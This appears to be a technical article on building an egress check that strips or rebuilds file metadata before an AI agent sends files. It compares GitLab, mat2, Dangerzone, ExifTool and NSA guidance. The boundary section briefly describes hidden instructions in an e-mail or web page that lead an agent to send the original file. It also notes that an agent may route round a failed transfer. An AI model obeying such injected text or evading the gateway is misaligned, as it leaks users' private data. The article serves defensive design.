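Before cleaning, GitLab has ExifTool list the picture's tags and removes these 29 names from the list. If no tags remain, it leaves the file unchanged. This saves work but makes the cleaning depend on which tags ExifTool finds. If a picture's only private content is a trailer from which ExifTool extracts no tags, GitLab would keep the trailer.

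The tag list applies only to JPEG and TIFF. GitLab accepts other formats without sanitizing them, so an iPhone photo saved in one of those formats keeps any address it contains. GitLab's *Uploads sanitize Rake tasks*, in a copy from July 2026, still mentions only JPG and TIFF.

### mat2's policy for unknown files in an archive

mat2 needs a rule for unknown formats because a ZIP archive can contain anything. Its option `--unknown-members`, which mat2 (2025) describes in the manual for version 0.14.0, accepts three values. Suppose an agent wants to send a ZIP with 40 photographs and a file called `project.xyz`, whose format mat2 doesn't support:

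| Policy | Result |
|---|---|
| `abort` (default) | an error message and no cleaned archive |
| `omit` | an archive with 40 cleaned photographs |
| `keep` | an archive with 40 cleaned photographs and the uncleaned `project.xyz` |

Both `abort` and `omit` work as allowlists in mat2: `abort` stops the transfer if a part is unlisted, and `omit` drops that part. `keep` lets the unlisted part through with its metadata intact, which is made worse by the word "cleaned" in the archive's name. According to mat2's implementation notes, Voisin strongly discourages changing the default. For an agent, `omit` is safe for privacy, but the recipient may get a project that no longer opens. With `abort`, the agent at least learns that something is missing.

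mat2's threat model also requires that the program never fail silently, and that it leave the file untouched if it does fail. That is good for a person, who can read the error and try again. A script has to read the error too, because the untouched original is still in the folder with all its metadata.

### Dangerzone's conversion to pixels

Dangerzone is a free program for journalists, who often have to open documents from strangers. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Dangerzone* describes how the program converts PDFs, office documents and images. Inside a sandbox, an environment cut off from the rest of the computer, the program converts the document to a PDF and then each page to raw colour values. Outside the sandbox, it builds a new PDF from those values.

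Only the pixels cross from one side to the other, in a very simple format. An A4 page at 150 pixels per inch measures 1,240 by 1,754 pixels, or 6,524,880 bytes at three bytes per pixel. A receiving program that knows the page's dimensions can reject data of any other length, which leaves no room for anything besides the pixels.

Dangerzone can also restore searchable text, which mat2's page images lack. According to The Eclectic Light Company's *How to open a suspicious document or app* (2026), the program runs text recognition on the new pages. It recognises only text visible on the page, so text hidden under a black rectangle does not return. Recognition can introduce errors, though, and a wrong digit in an invoice number would be hard to notice.

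Journalists use Dangerzone mainly on incoming files, but it also works on outgoing ones. It aims to remove both malware and metadata that could identify a source. It suits reports and scanned letters, but its output is always a PDF, so it's a poor choice for a photograph meant for a website, and it can't help with video.

### The NSA's guidance for each format

Governments have long needed to check files that move from a secret network to a public one. The US National Security Agency, or NSA, published a series of "inspection and sanitization" guides for people who write such filters. Each takes a format apart and examines its elements for three risks:

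- data disclosure, when a file contains information its sender didn't mean to share
- data hiding, when someone conceals information in a file on purpose
- data attack, when a file exploits a flaw in the program that opens it

The guides cover JPEG's basic file format (2012), GIF (2015), TIFF (2017), and EXIF, PNG and MPEG-2 (2018), among others. Examining every element is the right preparation for writing a structure allowlist, because the writer has to decide whether to allow each one. But these guides are older than Exif 3.0 and the 2025 edition of PNG, and the agency's list of publications up to June 2019 has no entry for HEIC.

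Two NSA papers deal with content that a structure list lets through. One covers JSON, a text format for structured data, and warns that checking a file against a schema, which defines the permitted fields, isn't enough to prevent unauthorised transfers. Filters also have to search the values for forbidden words. The text in an image's Copyright tag needs the same search. The other paper describes using text recognition to find classification markings in images. An agent's operator could use this method to look for customer names or e-mail addresses in screenshots, since neither stripping nor an allowlist removes text from the pixels.

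### Six files through both designs

The table compares two versions of strip-by-default with one allowlist. The first version runs `exiftool -all=` on every file, and the second runs mat2 0.15.0. The allowlist permits JPEG, PNG, PDF and MP4. It processes the first three with mat2's full mode and MP4 with the ffmpeg command that copies one video and one audio track. The results follow from how the tools handle each format, not from a test run.

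| File | Strip with ExifTool | Strip with mat2 | Allowlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG with a stale thumbnail | thumbnail gone; picture may lie on its side | thumbnail gone | thumbnail gone |
| PNG with a prompt | prompt gone; a private chunk may stay | prompt and private chunk gone | prompt and private chunk gone |
| HEIC photo | EXIF gone; thumbnail or depth map may stay | no cleaned copy without `-L` | transfer stops |
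| MP4 with a GPS track | route stays | route probably stays | route gone |
| PDF with a photo inside | old author's name and photo's location recoverable | both gone; text not selectable | both gone; text not selectable |
| Unknown format | no cleaned copy | no cleaned copy | transfer stops |

ExifTool cleans the JPEG well, and also the PNG unless it contains a private chunk. It leaves private data in the MP4 and the PDF, and may leave some in the HEIC. mat2's only likely leak is the route in the MP4.

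What happens to the HEIC and the unknown format depends on the script that calls the remover. If the script sends the original when no cleaned copy exists, both files go out with all their metadata. If it fails closed by stopping, the remover's supported formats in effect become a format allowlist. Failing closed is the easiest improvement to a strip-by-default check because it takes only a few lines of code. It doesn't help with the MP4, because mat2 supports that format and reports success.

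The allowlist leaks no metadata from these files, but it blocks two of the six. The agent can convert the HEIC photo to JPEG and submit the new file. A person has to decide what to do with the file in the unknown format.

### The egress check, step by step

The following order combines a format list with rebuilding. The check should work on its own copy of the file, in a folder the agent can't write to, so that nothing can change the file during the check.

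**1. Identify the type from the content.** A file's name proves nothing about its format. GitLab's cleaner for old uploads selects files whose names end in .jpg, .jpeg or .tiff, so it would skip a photograph called `scan.tif`. The first bytes are a better guide:

| Bytes | Type |
|---|---|
| FF D8 FF | JPEG |
| 89 50 4E 47 0D 0A 1A 0A | PNG |
| `%PDF-` | PDF |
| `ftyp` at bytes 4–7, then for example `heic` | HEIC |
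| `ftyp` at bytes 4–7, then for example `isom` or `mp42` | MP4 |

These bytes can be misleading too, because a skilled person can build a file that is valid in two formats. Decoding the file in step 3 strictly as the type found here normally removes the second format.

The check should refuse any file whose type it doesn't recognize or whose extension doesn't match its content. The error message should list the allowed formats and how to convert to them, since an agent that gets only "transfer failed" is more likely to try to send the file another way. The check can either refuse archives or unpack them and check every file inside.

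**3. Rebuild or strip.** The check processes pictures, PDFs and videos with the methods in the last column of the table above. If a photographer needs the original quality, the check can delete the metadata in place and copy back a short list of tags. Credits and provenance records need their own exceptions at this step.

The fourth step is to inspect the cleaned file with a second parser that shares no code with the remover. mat2 uses ExifTool to clean GIFs, so checking a cleaned GIF with ExifTool would probably miss whatever the cleaning missed.

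**5. The agent replaces the file name.** `ana_ruiz_clinic.jpg` becomes a random name with the extension that fits the type from step 1. Someone who reported an issue on GitLab's tracker recommended random names because users forget to remove personal information from file names. The new name shouldn't be a hash of the original file, because anyone who has the original could compute the same hash and confirm the match. If people need readable names, a neutral one such as `chart-1.png` also works.

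**6. Sending only the new file.** The check itself should upload the exact file it inspected. If any step fails or produces no output, it sends nothing. Afterwards it deletes its temporary copies.

A log helps when something goes wrong later. The NSA designed an XML report format in which each filter in a chain records what it verified, inspected or changed. A simpler log would be enough for most agents, but it shouldn't contain the removed values, or it will store the same sensitive data, such as addresses, that was stripped from the files.

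### Why an empty report doesn't prove a clean file

For step 4, ExifTool's FAQ gives a command that extracts everything the program can read:

`exiftool -ee3 -U -G3:1 -api requestall=3 -api largefilesupport FILE`

| Option | Effect |
|---|---|
| `-ee3` | reads embedded data, such as a video's GPS track, as thoroughly as ExifTool can |
| `-U` | includes tags that ExifTool can't name |
| `-G3:1` | shows where each value is in the file |
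| `-api requestall=3` | adds tags that ExifTool otherwise produces only on request |
| `-api largefilesupport` | allows very large files |

ExifTool leaves out much of this by default because extracting it can take considerably longer for some files.

The check should compare the output with a list of expected tags instead of searching it for "GPS". A rebuilt JPEG has a size, dimensions and a few technical values, and any other tag should stop the transfer. GitLab's 17 ignored names are a reasonable starting point for the list.

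An empty report doesn't prove that a file is clean because, according to the mat2 manual, there is no reliable way to detect every kind of metadata in a complex format. GitLab therefore risks missing metadata when it skips pictures that have only expected tags. An agent's check should rebuild every file and use the inspection only to reject files.

The inspection is still worthwhile because it can catch a remover that silently failed, an update that changed a default setting, or a script that picked up the wrong file. For JPEGs, ExifTool's `-validate` option adds some structural checks, but ExifTool isn't designed as a validator, and the FAQ points to JHOVE, which is. JHOVE's *JPEG-hul Module* recognises and validates JPEG files. A photograph with GPS coordinates can still be a valid JPEG, so validation can support the comparison of tags but can't replace it.

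### Why the check belongs at the boundary

Writing "remove metadata before sharing files" in the agent's instructions is easier than stripping metadata by default, but less reliable, because the agent has to follow the instruction every time. If it does so 99.5% of the time, five files in every thousand go out uncleaned. An e-mail or web page that the agent reads may also contain a hidden request to send the original file, and the agent may obey it.

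People have the same difficulty with written rules, as the uncleaned PDFs on the NSA's own website show.

A check at the boundary doesn't rely on the agent's memory or judgment. The agent's environment has no direct network access or passwords for outside services. A separate program, the gateway, has both. To send a file, the agent hands it to the gateway, which runs the six steps.

The gateway has to cover every route, as GitLab's experience shows. GitLab removed location data from pictures that users uploaded through the website. *Exif metadata not stripped when creating new Issue and Merge Requests* (muthu199503, August 2020) reported that pictures sent by e-mail kept it, because the e-mail route didn't include the cleaning step. *Commit 5dd9cc8f* (Nguyen) added the step there, with a setting that skips any file type the sanitizer doesn't support, so those attachments still pass uncleaned.

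The reporter who recommended random file names had found a third route, GitLab group logos. The sample logo is weak evidence, though, because the only metadata value named for it is in the Copyright tag, which GitLab's allowlist keeps on purpose.

An agent can send files out by even more routes than a website can, including e-mail, chat, Git, cloud storage and any API it can call. It can also encode a file as text and paste it into a message, so the gateway should refuse long blocks of encoded data or decode and check them. A file check can't stop an agent from reading an address in a photograph's metadata and typing it into an e-mail. Preventing that requires checking the text or keeping the original metadata from the agent.

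### The remover as a security risk

A metadata remover reads complicated files, often from strangers, and a flaw in it can let a malicious file take over the computer, as the 2021 attacks on GitLab showed. GitLab used file extensions to choose which uploads to clean with ExifTool, which ignores the extension and picks a parser based on the content. An attacker could therefore upload a file with a JPEG extension that ExifTool would read as another format whose parser had a flaw. A check that identifies the type from the content and rejects any type not on an allowlist would have stopped such a file before ExifTool opened it.

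Kaspersky (2026) reported a newer flaw, CVE-2026-3102, in ExifTool 13.49 and earlier on macOS. An attacker could put commands in an image's metadata, and ExifTool would run them. Harvey fixed the flaw in version 13.50, released on 7 February 2026.

The attack works only if ExifTool prints raw values instead of readable ones, as Kaspersky's *The ExifTool vulnerability* explains. Photographers seldom need raw values, but programs often use them because a plain number is easier to process than a phrase such as "Rotated 90 CW". An automated check on a Mac is therefore probably more exposed than a person running ExifTool by hand. Updating the main copy of ExifTool may not be enough, since some photo applications include their own, older copy.

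Voisin had removed mat2's sandbox in *mat2 0.14.0*, less than four months before that fix. The sandbox had caused problems, and he found it annoying to test and considered it only a best-effort measure. The one significant benefit he saw in it was protection against command injection in ExifTool, and CVE-2026-3102 is that kind of flaw. The old sandbox wouldn't have helped, because it ran only on Linux and the flaw affects only macOS, but the next such flaw may affect Linux too.

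Operators who now have to isolate mat2 themselves can take Dangerzone's design as a model. In *Safe Ride into the Dangerzone*, Métaireau, Pyrgiotis and Perot (2024) assume that a determined attacker will find a flaw in the program that opens the document and take control of that program, so the protection has to work after the break-in. Since Dangerzone 0.7.0, the program has run inside two nested containers that isolate it from the rest of the computer. It has no network access and can't change its own system files. The inner container uses gVisor, a Google program that handles most requests that would otherwise reach the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. An attacker has to break out of gVisor before reaching the kernel.

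An agent's remover can run under similar limits. It needs one input file and a place for the result, but no network, no passwords and no access to the user's other files. It also needs a time limit, and Mbin's default is ten seconds. The check should treat a timeout as a failure.

The inspection in step 4 has its own risk, because the extract-everything command makes ExifTool read more parts of the file than usual. Running the command on the rebuilt picture is safer than running it on the original, because re-encoding has removed any commands hidden in the old metadata.
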